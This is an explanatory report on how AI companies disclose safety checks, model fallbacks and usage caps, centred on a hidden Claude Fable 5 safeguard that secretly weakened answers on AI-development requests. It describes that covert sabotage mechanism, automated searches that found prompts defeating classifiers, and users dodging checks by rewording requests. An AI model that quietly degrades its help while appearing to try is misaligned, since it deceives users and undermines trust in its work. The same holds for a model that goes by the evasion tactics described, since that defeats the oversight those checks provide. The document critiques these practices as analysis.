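Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as hype to justify monopolistic behavior. When a restriction presented as a safety measure also holds back competitors, people have more reason to doubt the next safety measure, even one with no commercial benefit.

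Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast.ai, argued that the policy wouldn't slow AI down, because Anthropic could still use its best model to build the next one. He proposed the opposite rule, that the company with the leading model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. His argument is a good objection to Anthropic's stated concern about the overall pace of development. It doesn't address the narrower concern that other developers may have weaker safeguards, but to share that concern, people have to accept Anthropic's judgment of its own safeguards.

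Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, asked why requests about AI research didn't get the same visible downgrade as the other areas. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he described the release as a mix of reasonable safety policies and "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". He thought a uniform policy would have been much easier to support. After the reversal, he wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* (2026) that he had expected Anthropic to restrict AI research eventually, and that the silent manipulation had damaged his trust in the company more than a restriction would have.

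Mowshowitz went further in Anthropic's favor, and considered it legitimate for the company to keep rivals from using Fable to build competing models, even if the motive was mainly competitive. He objected to hiding the interventions, burying the disclosure in the system card and "aggressively framing this as a pure safety mechanism". On this view, the complaint of deception would have had little basis if Anthropic had made the restriction visible and cited competition as the reason. People like Howard and Lambert would still have objected to the loss of access.

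Mowshowitz also thought some of the outrage was excessive. He argued that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, for example by training a model to avoid sexual or violent material. The comparison is only partly fair, because that kind of training gives the model a general tendency, whereas Fable's safeguard made the model's help worse on particular requests while the model still appeared to be trying.

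He gave Anthropic top marks for reversing the policy so quickly and a lower grade for its explanation, and mostly considered the matter settled. According to Mowshowitz, Ball also credited the company with quickly doing the right thing. Lambert said the change addressed a key concern but didn't fully restore trust.

### The case for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic had a serious argument for secrecy. Someone who wants to get past a visible safeguard can keep rewording a request until no notice appears. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) cites a method from the UK AI Security Institute that automates this search and found prompts that defeated Anthropic's classifiers. If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker has to judge whether each answer is slightly worse than it should be, which is slow and uncertain.

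Secrecy also lets a company target a restriction more narrowly. If attackers can find the exact boundary of a visible check, they can change a forbidden request just enough to get past it. The company can respond by widening the check, but then it flags more harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic said the hidden version had allowed it to target requests narrowly and release the model quickly, with very few of these false positives.

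Some users soon adapted to the visible checks. Mowshowitz quoted a researcher who said, perhaps jokingly, that Fable helped with his work as long as he constantly mentioned safety and never used the word "improve", a tactic that a rival could also use.

If silence protects better, Anthropic should have wanted it even more for cyberattacks and biological weapons, yet it used visible notices there from the start. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. So it hid the restriction partly because it wanted to release Fable soon, and it could have launched later instead. Lambert said bluntly that a company that can't meet its safety targets shouldn't release the model.

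When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that keeping the check hard to evade would mean more false positives until it had improved the classifiers. One person reported a downgrade to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. Another said Fable's classifier had flagged a question about an obscure paper from 2012. These reports don't show how common the mistakes were, and the revised section of the system card gives no new figure to replace the 0.03%.

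There was little time to find out, because Anthropic suspended Fable for all customers on June 12 to comply with a US government order restricting foreign nationals' access, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported. The order was separate from the hidden restriction and was reportedly prompted by a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

### Why unaffected researchers lost confidence

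If Anthropic's estimate was right, the hidden safeguard would have affected almost no one's work, but nobody could tell whether their own work was affected.

Suppose a researcher has an idea for making the training of small language models more stable. Fable writes the code, the experiment runs, and the new method does no better than the old one. Normally the main explanations are that the idea is bad or that the code contains an accidental mistake. The hidden safeguard added a third, that the safeguard had weakened the code by design. Asking Fable to try again wouldn't help, because the safeguard might weaken the second attempt too. Even if the safeguard had never been triggered, the researcher would have to check the code independently or rebuild it with another tool, losing much of the time Fable was supposed to save.

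The same problem affected people who wanted to measure Fable itself. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported concerns that the restriction would keep academic researchers from benchmarking the model. A low score on a test of AI engineering could have reflected Fable's ability or the safeguard. The tests for changed models would have helped little, because Fable had the restriction from its first day and outsiders had no unrestricted copy to compare it with.

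Safety researchers were in an awkward position because much of their work, such as training models to be safer or studying what happens inside them, resembles frontier development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that its author asked many friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the restriction. This made them very hesitant to use Fable.

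Mowshowitz's reasoning about the numbers explains how a rare intervention can do wide damage. If Fable weakens three of 10,000 requests and the people behind 300 requests worry about sabotage, 297 of them are mistaken, but no one can tell which three are right. If a visible check instead flags ten times as many requests, thirty people get an answer from Opus 4.8 and know it, and the rest have no reason to suspect this safeguard. Mowshowitz judged the visible check far less disruptive. He was probably right for most users, though perhaps not for the 27 additional people who get a weaker model for no good reason.

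Secrecy would also have made the safeguard harder to correct, because users can't report false positives they can't see. Users had complained about visible false positives from Anthropic's earlier classifiers, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* credits those complaints with making the classifiers more precise. Anthropic could also have widened the hidden restriction later, and users would at most have noticed that Fable seemed worse at some tasks.

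### Disclosure in a document and at the point of use

Anthropic did disclose the restriction in the system card, including which subjects it covered, why the company wanted it and how many requests it would probably affect. Without that passage, outsiders might never have discovered a safeguard that affected three requests in 10,000. The disclosure gave critics enough information to challenge the policy as a whole, and they succeeded in about a day and a half. A notice beside an individual answer could not have given them all of that information.

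But users couldn't tell from the document whether a particular answer was weaker. Most people also learned its contents secondhand, if at all. Both Quiroz-Gutierrez and the Center for AI Safety described the original policy as a hidden switch to a less capable model, although Anthropic had written that Fable would not fall back to a different model. Ordinary users were more likely to read the launch post, which left out the fourth safeguard.

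Disclosure at the point of use means telling the user when the limit takes effect. Someone who sees that Opus 4.8 wrote an answer can check it more carefully, reword the request, use another product or report a mistake. Lambert said he could now test Fable in his own work and know whether Anthropic was restricting him. However, a notice gives an attacker the same information. It also reaches only those who trigger the limit, so a customer deciding whether to subscribe still needs the document.

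Point-of-use disclosure can even help users who never see a notice, because they can infer that the limit didn't apply. That works only if they believe the company shows the notice whenever the limit applies. Anthropic promised to do this for the AI development safeguard when it reversed the policy. It had made a similar promise in the launch post, but that promise was true only of the three safeguards the post described, not of the one it omitted.

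## What do AI companies tell users when a safety check changes or blocks an answer?

Anthropic's apps now show a notice whenever a classifier sends a request to a less capable model. This includes requests about AI development, for which Claude Fable 5 at first gave weakened answers without telling users. OpenAI shows messages for many of its checks, but the wording varies, and users have sometimes found a different model answering without a clear explanation. Google's and Microsoft's filters block requests outright, and how much users learn about the cause depends on the product.

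| Product | What the user sees | Cause | Model that answered | Appeal or verified access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | A notice that the model switched | Help pages list the topics; developers get a topic code | Always labeled after a switch | Feedback button; verification for security and life sciences work |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex | A message about safety checks, or that the content can't be shown | Some messages name cybersecurity or biology | Labeled in some cases | Support; appeals for developers; verification for security and biology work |
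| Google's Gemini API | An error or an empty answer with a code | Usually named, sometimes "other" or "unspecified" | No switch described | Developers can adjust some filters |
| Microsoft's Copilot | A message that declines the request | Vague in one consumer's report | No switch described | Administrators can loosen the filter for approved staff |

### Anthropic's notices and charges

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable when a safety check flags a request about offensive cybersecurity, and the newer Opus 5 takes over when the request is about biology or AI development. The replacement is weaker than Fable and stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The flagged text remains in the conversation and may trigger the check again, so Anthropic suggests editing the message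 before switching back.

When a safety check flags a message, the Claude apps switch to a weaker model by default. Users can turn off this setting, called "Switch models when a message is flagged". A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to reword it or send it to a weaker model. A developer who has left Claude working on a large project might prefer a pause to an hour of edits by a weaker model. In the API, a flagged request ends in a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback.

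Anthropic charges for some of the requests it blocks. If a classifier stops a request before Claude has written anything, the customer pays when the topic is biology, AI development or distillation, but not when it is cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards and applies only to the topics where the company's false positive rates are lowest. Because there is no output to charge for, a short question costs almost nothing, but a request that includes a whole project's files costs more.

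The false positive rate depends on what Anthropic counts as a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as the classifier firing on content outside its intended scope. That scope includes "dual-use" research, which could serve either medicine or weapons. A virologist with a legitimate project can therefore be blocked and charged without the block counting as a false positive.

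In the same post, Anthropic justifies the biology check by citing tests that indicated Fable could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon. Legitimate research can look very similar to weapons work. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology requests blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In June, Understanding AI found that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing.

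### Anthropic's reason codes

Businesses that build on Claude get a reason code and a short explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Anthropic lists five codes, and the code field can also be empty.

| Code | Topic | Ground that Anthropic gives | Charge before any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware, exploits and similar requests | Possible cyber harm | No |
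| bio | Dangerous laboratory methods and similar requests | Possible biological harm | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Development of competing AI models | Its commercial terms | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Getting Claude to write out its internal reasoning | None | Yes |
| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy | The usage policy | No |
| null (empty) | None named | None | No |

Anthropic describes the empty value as normal and permanent, so developers shouldn't expect every refusal to come with a topic.

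If the developer has set up Anthropic's automatic fallback, the response names the model that answered and marks the point where one model took over from another. For about an hour after a fallback, the API may send further requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model. Those responses have no mark because no model declined anything on that turn. They still include the model's name, but a product that looks only for the mark would miss the switch and wouldn't tell its users about it.

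### OpenAI's additional safety checks

When OpenAI runs an extra check in Codex, its coding tool, the user may see the message "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time." The message includes an option to retry with a faster, less capable model, which for GPT-5.6 was Luna. Luna doesn't use these additional checks. If OpenAI decides it can't safely provide the answer, the user sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI says neither message by itself means it has found a policy violation.

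Older wording named the topic, for example "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", but the newer message mentions only that the reason is safety. A ChatGPT notice reproduced in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* is more helpful because it names cybersecurity, suggests rephrasing the request if the flag seems wrong, and links to a program for people who do authorized security work.

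OpenAI's account-level checks are the hardest to understand. An earlier version of its help article explained that they could slow down even a harmless question, that activity in Codex could affect ChatGPT and vice versa, and that the checks had no fixed duration because new requests that looked risky could extend them. The later version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, doesn't mention account-level checks, and OpenAI doesn't say there whether it still uses them. Someone wondering why a spreadsheet question triggered a safety message would no longer find the likely answer there.

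The earlier version also promised that Codex, and later ChatGPT, "will not silently switch models through this control". The control is the retry option, so the promise doesn't cover other systems that choose a model. In *Ask HN* (2026), a Codex subscriber reported that the tool had already switched models silently in February. It suddenly became slower and felt different one afternoon, so the subscriber turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 had answered a request meant for GPT-5.3-Codex. It happened again even though the subscriber had verified their identity for cybersecurity work. Nobody in the discussion confirmed whether a safety check was responsible.

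Developers who use OpenAI's API may get an error with the code "cyber_policy". According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily cut off a customer's access to a model if the customer's traffic looks too suspicious. If the customer gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned. Otherwise, the whole organization may lose access because of one person's requests. The restriction lasts seven days, but the customer can ask OpenAI to restore access sooner.

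The people who use that business's product have fewer options. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes blocking an individual user's identifier from GPT-5 after a high-confidence violation, which OpenAI says it currently can't reverse. In less serious cases, OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs more checks, and suggests that developers show a loading spinner in the meantime.

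### The dispute over GPT-4o

In September 2025, ChatGPT users who had chosen GPT-4o found that another model was writing some of the replies. The Decoder reported that OpenAI didn't notify users of the switches. One user's tests suggested that harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered a switch, as did questions about the model's persona. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that paying customers were angry that they couldn't turn the switching off.

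Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing a safety router that could send individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, which would handle them with extra care (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He added, "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked." But users would think to ask only if they already suspected a switch, and the model's answer could be wrong.

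OpenAI later put a "Used GPT-5" label under some replies, with a note that ChatGPT sends some sensitive conversations to models that handle them with extra care. In its help article about the label, OpenAI acknowledged that a model may misidentify itself and told users to rely on the label instead. A participant quoted the article in the forum discussion that began with Diana's *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth* (2025).

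The label named the model and gave a safety reason, but the dispute continued. One participant wrote that the mobile app showed no sign of a switch and the desktop version showed only a tiny icon. Another user, in *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, complained that the model had been switched without disclosure, even though the answers carried the label.

Some users didn't believe the safety reason. They argued that OpenAI wanted to save money, since it charged developers less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, and one claimed to have screenshots of switches in non-sensitive conversations. Another participant replied that prices also depend on competition, and noted that Google charged the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro as OpenAI did for GPT-5. The screenshots wouldn't prove that the motive was to save money either, because an inaccurate classifier would also switch harmless conversations.

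OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which are more expensive to run, so saving money can't explain those switches, though it could still explain others. In December 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had removed its general model router for free users and subscribers to the $5 plan. According to a source, the long waits for reasoning models had reduced daily use. The extra reasoning was also expensive.

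Removing the router also meant that OpenAI stopped sending distressed users on those plans to special models. OpenAI justified this by saying that the new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, did better on safety tests, which would make the router less necessary. But OpenAI kept the router for the more expensive plans, so safety alone doesn't explain why the other plans lost it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), and the accusation about cost was still unresolved.

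A label that names the model but not the cause can leave a user with even less information. One user selected GPT-5.5, but every answer was labelled GPT-5.4 (*GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*). The user exported their account data, found both model names in it and asked other forum members whether the cause was a routing error or an experiment. OpenAI's support staff had promised to pass the case to specialists, but four days later the user had heard nothing more. A safety check or a quota rule could have produced the same label.

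### Google's codes and Microsoft's filters

Google gives developers a more varied set of codes. Its *Safety and content filters* lists the finish reasons for why Gemini stopped writing. SAFETY means an adjustable filter found harmful content, SPII means the answer contained sensitive personal information, and RECITATION means it may have repeated source material. MAX_TOKENS is unrelated to safety and means the answer reached the length limit set in the request. Separate block reasons explain why Gemini rejected a prompt before answering.

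Google may also return the filter's scores. In one of its examples, the filter blocks an answer that scored 0.95 for probability of dangerous content and 0.43 for severity. The probability score shows the developer the filter's confidence, which a topic code alone doesn't.

The code OTHER is much less informative because it covers every cause that has no code of its own. Google notes beside it that Gemini doesn't support all languages, so Gemini might return OTHER both for a prompt in an unsupported language, which is a technical problem, and for one that breaks an unnamed rule. Another code means only that the reason is unspecified.

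A newer version of the interface returns an error with one of four codes: safety, jailbreak, prohibited_content or blocklist. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters are off by default for recent models. When one of them blocks an answer, the developer has usually turned it on. Google always blocks some content, such as material that endangers children.

These codes go to the developer's program, so its users see only what the developer passes on. AI Studio, Google's tool for trying out its models, shows a "Content blocked" message, and users can hold the pointer over it to see the category and probability. Google's two guides don't cover its consumer app.

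Microsoft says its filter for developers on its Azure cloud sorts harmful text into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each on four severity levels. Microsoft has written a guide for its own employees to the prompts that its workplace Copilot rejects, with workarounds and places to report problems.

Employers can also change what workplace Copilot will discuss. Administrators can loosen the filter for approved roles, because staff may need to work with medical reports, criminal evidence or social work files (kurtsh, 2026). Protections for copyright and against biological threats stay in place. Two colleagues could get different results from the same question because their employer has given them different permissions.

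A consumer whose prompt is blocked has no administrator to ask. In *Microsoft Copilot Suspension*, Padilla (2026) reported that Copilot suddenly rejected prompts he had used for months. The message he received, "it seems this topic is off-limits for me", didn't identify the topic or rule involved. While he was trying to find out why, Copilot suspended him for an hour, and he wrote that support was no help. He didn't publish the prompts, so readers can't judge whether the block was correct.

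### Verified access

It is often impossible to tell from a request whether the person wants to protect a system or attack it. OpenAI's example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from the code's owner or from someone planning to exploit it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced looser restrictions for people who prove their identity and use the models for defensive work.

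OpenAI later demonstrated the difference by asking GPT-5.5 for code that exploits a published security hole. An ordinary user got the cybersecurity notice or an offer of safer help, while a verified user got working code and instructions. This is good evidence that the limit has a safety reason, because the model could do the task and OpenAI lifted the restriction once it knew more about who was asking.

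The program is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI says individuals must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, a physical security key and proof of identity. Requiring a security key is easy to justify on safety grounds, since a thief who got into a verified account would also get the looser restrictions. The safety reason for requiring a paid plan is less clear, although payment records might help to identify people. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

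Approved users can still get refusals and fallbacks. OpenAI also removed some people's Blue access because of a technical fault in its verification process, and apologized. Anyone affected could then have received a safety refusal caused by that fault.

Anthropic runs separate verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but approval doesn't always cover the newest model. Opus 5.5 isn't available in the cybersecurity program, so a security team that wants looser restrictions on an Opus model has to use an older one, such as Opus 5.

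### What a topic code leaves out

A reason code usually names a topic, so the user has to infer whether the reason is technical, commercial or about safety. This is easy for "bio", since preventing biological harm is clearly a safety reason. The code "frontier_llm" appears in the same format, but its stated reason is commercial.

Anthropic's codes also don't identify the text that triggered the check. In the earlier example of an old attack log in a project folder, the developer would learn the topic from the code "cyber", but not that the log was the trigger. The developer might reword a harmless question several times while the log stayed in the folder. Anthropic could help by identifying the file, but this would also show an attacker what to change.

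### The case for blocking distillation

Anthropic's help pages list its checks against distillation alongside those for cybersecurity and biology. The distillation checks block attempts to extract Claude's internal reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model. Anthropic doesn't send these blocked requests to a weaker model.

The developer page uses the code "reasoning_extraction" and explains what tends to trigger it. One common cause is a prompt that tells Claude to fill in a scratchpad before answering, which a developer might write only to make the answers easier to check. The page offers good alternatives, such as asking for a short explanation or reading the summary of Claude's reasoning that the API can provide. It doesn't explain why Anthropic blocks the full reasoning.

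Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason to stop people from using Claude's reasoning to copy the model. The safety reason is that a copy would run without Anthropic's classifiers, identity checks or power to close accounts. If Fable can help someone develop a biological weapon, a copy with even part of that ability could help people whom Anthropic would have stopped. How strong this argument is depends on how much dangerous ability a copy would gain from the reasoning. Neither of Anthropic's help pages includes this argument or any evidence of how much a copy would gain.

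The design of the block fits both a safety reason and a commercial one. A weaker model's reasoning could still be useful for training, so there is little point in falling back to one. The summaries suggest that Anthropic is worried only about people copying the full reasoning, not about their learning how Claude reached an answer. The help pages list exemptions for vetted researchers in cybersecurity and biology, but none for this block. That could indicate a commercial motive, but a company worried about safety might also refuse exemptions, because it couldn't take the reasoning back after a leak.

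The block is best classified as having a mixed reason, although Anthropic cites no commercial ground for it, as it does for "frontier_llm".

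## How do companies explain usage caps, paid tiers and delayed releases?

A company can disclose that a usage cap exists, how large it is, when it changes and why. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX made five well-documented changes to their caps in 2025 and 2026. They gave some reason each time but never the exact size of the cap, and they gave two of the explanations only after users had complained. Companies also hold back whole models, usually citing safety or capacity.

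### Anthropic's weekly limits of 2025

In late July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Pro and Max subscribers, in addition to the cap that resets every five hours. The new limits started on August 28. In an email to subscribers, copied in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, the company blamed two groups for straining capacity for everyone: people who shared accounts or resold access, which its rules forbid, and people who ran Claude day and night in the background. In posts reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic also cited cost, saying one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan".

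That figure probably reflects the prices Anthropic charges developers, so the company's own cost would have been lower, but even a tenth of the figure would be well above the fee. Anthropic also had capacity problems that summer, so cost and capacity were both reasons for the limits, and the company disclosed both.

VentureBeat reported that Anthropic gave no exact weekly limits, only an estimate that most subscribers to the largest Max plan could expect 240 to 480 hours of Sonnet 4 and 24 to 40 hours of Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so one Sonnet session running nonstop would stay under even the lower estimate, while a nonstop Opus session would reach its limit within two days. The limits were therefore aimed at people who ran several sessions at once or relied on the most expensive model, a narrower group than "running Claude 24/7" suggests.

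Based on past usage, Anthropic expected the limits to affect less than 5% of subscribers. Subscribers had no precise number to check their own usage against.

### Anthropic's peak-hour limits of 2026

In March 2026, Claude users began to run out of their five-hour allowance sooner than before. They complained for days before Anthropic confirmed that it had changed the limits, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). An employee, Thariq, confirmed the change in a thread on X; it was not announced in an official notice. The allowance on the free, Pro and Max plans ran out faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, while the weekly limits stayed the same. Thariq estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. Pro subscribers were the most affected, and only about 2% of those on the largest Max plan would notice a difference.

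Anthropic had publicized a more welcome change much better. *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026), an Anthropic help page, gave exact dates and times for a doubling of the five-hour allowance outside those same peak hours from March 13 to March 28. According to the page, users' usage during peak hours remained unchanged. The promotion did not affect peak-hour limits, but by March 27 they had changed separately.

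Anthropic applied the tighter limits only in the busiest hours and dropped them after the SpaceX deal in May, which points to a real shortage. But the shortage could have come partly from how Anthropic divided its chips between customers and new models, so it doesn't settle users' suspicion about Mythos, which the company denied.

### OpenAI's five-hour cap

OpenAI lifted the five-hour cap on Codex and on Work, its tool for longer office tasks, on July 13, 2026, and restored it for Plus subscribers on August 25, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI abruptly restores harsh 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus*. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex and ChatGPT, announced the cap's return the evening before.

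Sottiaux gave two reasons for the cap in his post, which Mendes quotes in full in *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*. The cap would spread the load on OpenAI's computers, which allowed the company to keep the weekly allowance generous. It would also keep Plus subscribers, whom he described as "relatively casual and new users", from accidentally using up their whole week's allowance and being confused.

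The first reason makes sense, because if 1,000 subscribers all spend their week's allowance on Monday, OpenAI needs about five times as many chips as it would if they spread the same work evenly over five days. Two details suggest that money also played a part. Plus subscribers who reach the cap can buy credits and carry on, which adds load just when the cap is meant to reduce it. Pro subscribers, who have larger allowances, don't have the cap, although Gangwar noted that OpenAI might extend it to them later. Neither detail rules out the technical reason, because most people won't pay for credits and there may be too few Pro subscribers to matter much.

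The second reason is weaker. One user in OpenAI's *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread* wrote that they do only a few tasks a month and that the cap now stops them from finishing one. Sottiaux said he wanted to help casual users like this one. Someone who works in rare, long sessions is unlikely to use up a weekly allowance by accident but can easily use up a five-hour one. If confusion had been the main problem, OpenAI could have shown a warning or made the cap optional.

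Users drew harsher conclusions. *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), published by The AI Downside, a website that documents problems with AI, collected comments from that week. One person felt "forced to upgrade" after the cap interrupted a project. Another compared usage timers to a Skinner box, a cage in which psychologists train animals with rewards, and suspected that companies were trying to form a habit. The comments contain no evidence of that. OpenAI had reset everyone's weekly usage early several times that summer to celebrate milestones such as a million more active users, so ordinary promotion is a simpler explanation.

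The comments are better evidence that people couldn't plan their usage. One user had been saving their allowance and felt they had wasted 80% of what remained when it reset unexpectedly. Another hit a limit at 4 a.m. Eastern time, when they had assumed demand would be low, though it would have been 9 a.m. in London. The website also quoted satisfied users, including one who called the value of the $20 plan "insane".

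### The merged allowance and a billing mistake

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT and Codex would share one allowance on the Plus, Pro and Business plans from December. According to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, the company would measure usage in tokens, and harder tasks and more advanced models would generally use more of them. Chats with the fast Instant model wouldn't count toward the allowance. OpenAI said it was making the change because it was bringing the abilities of Work into the main ChatGPT experience, and it didn't mention cost or capacity.

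OpenAI wrote that it expected most users would not have to wait for a reset more often than before. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT und Codex teilen sich bald ein Limit*, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that a small share of the heaviest users would reach their limits sooner, which the help page does not mention. Both statements can be true, but the second is more useful to a developer who runs Codex all evening and then has too little left for research in ChatGPT the next morning. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the size of the shared allowance. Without that number, nobody outside the company can check whether merging the limits was neutral for most people or a reduction.

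This became even harder after November 26, when Sottiaux acknowledged that OpenAI had been undercounting most people's use of two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, since their launch. After the correction, subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster with Astra and 25% faster with Sol than in the week before. If "40% faster" means that the same use now counts 1.4 times as much, an Astra allowance that used to last five days now lasts about three and a half.

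Barlow (2026), in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, presented OpenAI's correction of undercounted usage as bad news for paying customers, which it was. It was also a better disclosure than most, because OpenAI named the models, the cause and the size of the change. The company charged nothing for the usage it had undercounted and gave subscribers a free reset to use later. Sottiaux added that the allowance still lasted longer on both models than on their predecessors. But he gave the change only as a percentage, so subscribers still didn't know how large the allowance was.

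A few days later, a Plus subscriber reported using a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*. At that rate, the allowance would run out in 28 minutes. The corrected meter, the shared allowance, an unusually demanding task or a new fault could each have contributed. Correcting the meter would fix a technical fault, while sharing the allowance would be a product decision with a possible commercial motive, but the usage display looks the same in either case. Users asked OpenAI to explain how it calculates usage, because they can't tell from a number of tokens how much work they can get done.

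### Elon Musk's explanation for Grok Bot

Grok Bot is an AI agent that browses websites, drafts emails and processes invoices for its users. SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business xAI, launched it in August 2026. Over the weekend of October 31, some subscribers found their weekly allowance had suddenly run out. One subscriber's usage went from 56% to 100% of the allowance in an hour, and others reported losing the rest of their allowance without using the product.

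Few companies give a commercial reason for a limit as plainly as Musk did when a user asked for a reset. He replied on X, "The cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue." 黄 (2026) reports in *Grok Bot暗暗砍额度，马斯克承认：成本难持续* that he also confirmed the unusual consumption was not a malfunction.

Users were angry anyway. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were 'unsustainably high'* reported widespread irritation, and TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) describes complaints on Reddit that nobody had warned subscribers. One person calculated that Grok Bot had in effect become three times as expensive, and another said the company had cut the cap in half. When someone else complained, Musk asked whether the higher plan would be too expensive for them, which probably didn't calm people who felt they had lost part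 of what they had already bought.

Musk published no figures on Grok Bot's costs or revenue, so outsiders can test his explanation only indirectly. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Grok Bot is growing fast* that the product had 800,000 paying weekly users in early October, twice as many as in September, and that people were using it more each week. Musk's explanation is plausible because subscribers pay a fixed fee, so heavier use raises costs without raising revenue. Meta described a similar problem with its assistant Muse.

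SpaceX's accounts don't show whether Musk is right. Its AI division made an operating profit of $431 million on revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it could have done so even if Grok Bot lost a lot of money. Much of the growth in revenue came from renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. If all 800,000 Grok Bot users paid $30 a month, the price of the cheapest plan, they would bring in about $72 million a quarter, or around 1% of the division's revenue.

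The scarcity was also partly a choice, because SpaceX rents out computing power. Musk told analysts that SpaceX aimed to divide its computing power equally between its own products and outside customers, and that these customers were renewing their contracts at higher prices. SpaceX can't rent out chips that are serving Grok Bot subscribers. So the limit had a commercial reason, as Musk said, although "unsustainable" may mean that other uses of the chips paid better rather than that SpaceX couldn't afford to continue.

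The reaction to this one case can't show that honesty about money backfires. SpaceX also cut the allowance without notice, didn't publish the new limits, and left it unclear which plans the cut affected. People might have been just as angry about those things if Musk had blamed a chip shortage, or angrier if he had said nothing. Many also have strong opinions about Musk himself, and satisfied customers seldom post about their usage limits. Isolating the effect of a commercial motive would take experiments in which only the stated reason varies.

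The case shows that a candid reason given afterwards may not prevent anger about a sudden loss, but it can still help customers decide what to do. An allowance that disappears without use looks like a bug, and in August a user of another AI service had filed a bug report about a meter that jumped to about 50% right after a reset. After Musk replied, Grok Bot subscribers knew there was no point in waiting for a repair and could decide whether to upgrade, ration their use or cancel.

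### Which of the four things do companies leave out?

| Change | Existence | Size | Timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weekly limits, 2025 | Announced | Estimated hours, with wide ranges | A month's notice | Capacity, cost and misuse |
| Anthropic's peak-hour limits, 2026 | Confirmed after complaints | Share of users affected only | Daily hours given, but no advance notice | High demand |
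| OpenAI's five-hour cap, 2026 | Announced | Not in the announcement | One day's notice | Load on computers; confused users |
| OpenAI's merged allowance, 2026 | Announced | Not disclosed | "December", without a day | Merging of products |
| Grok Bot's reduced allowance, 2026 | Confirmed after complaints | Not disclosed | No notice | Cost |

Companies most often omit the size of a limit. Even plan descriptions tend to give it only in relation to another plan. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed limits for Pro subscribers as 5 or 20 times higher than those for Plus, which helps someone choose between the two but doesn't tell them how much work either will cover. Business customers may not get even that comparison. In *Codex allowance for ChatGPT Business seats feels much less durable than Plus*, a discussion started by originis on OpenAI's forum, a Business customer asked how the plan's Codex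 allowance compared with that of Plus. Someone replied with an offer to pass on a feature request for "clearer plan transparency". Another participant guessed that Business customers got 30% or 40% as much as Plus subscribers.

Companies have a reasonable excuse for not publishing a fixed message limit. The same number of messages can require very different amounts of computing, so a promise of 100 messages would be too generous for some people and too strict for others. This excuse is weaker now that OpenAI measures usage in tokens, because it could publish a token allowance for each model with examples of what typical tasks consume. A published number would also make later reductions visible, which may be one reason companies avoid giving one.

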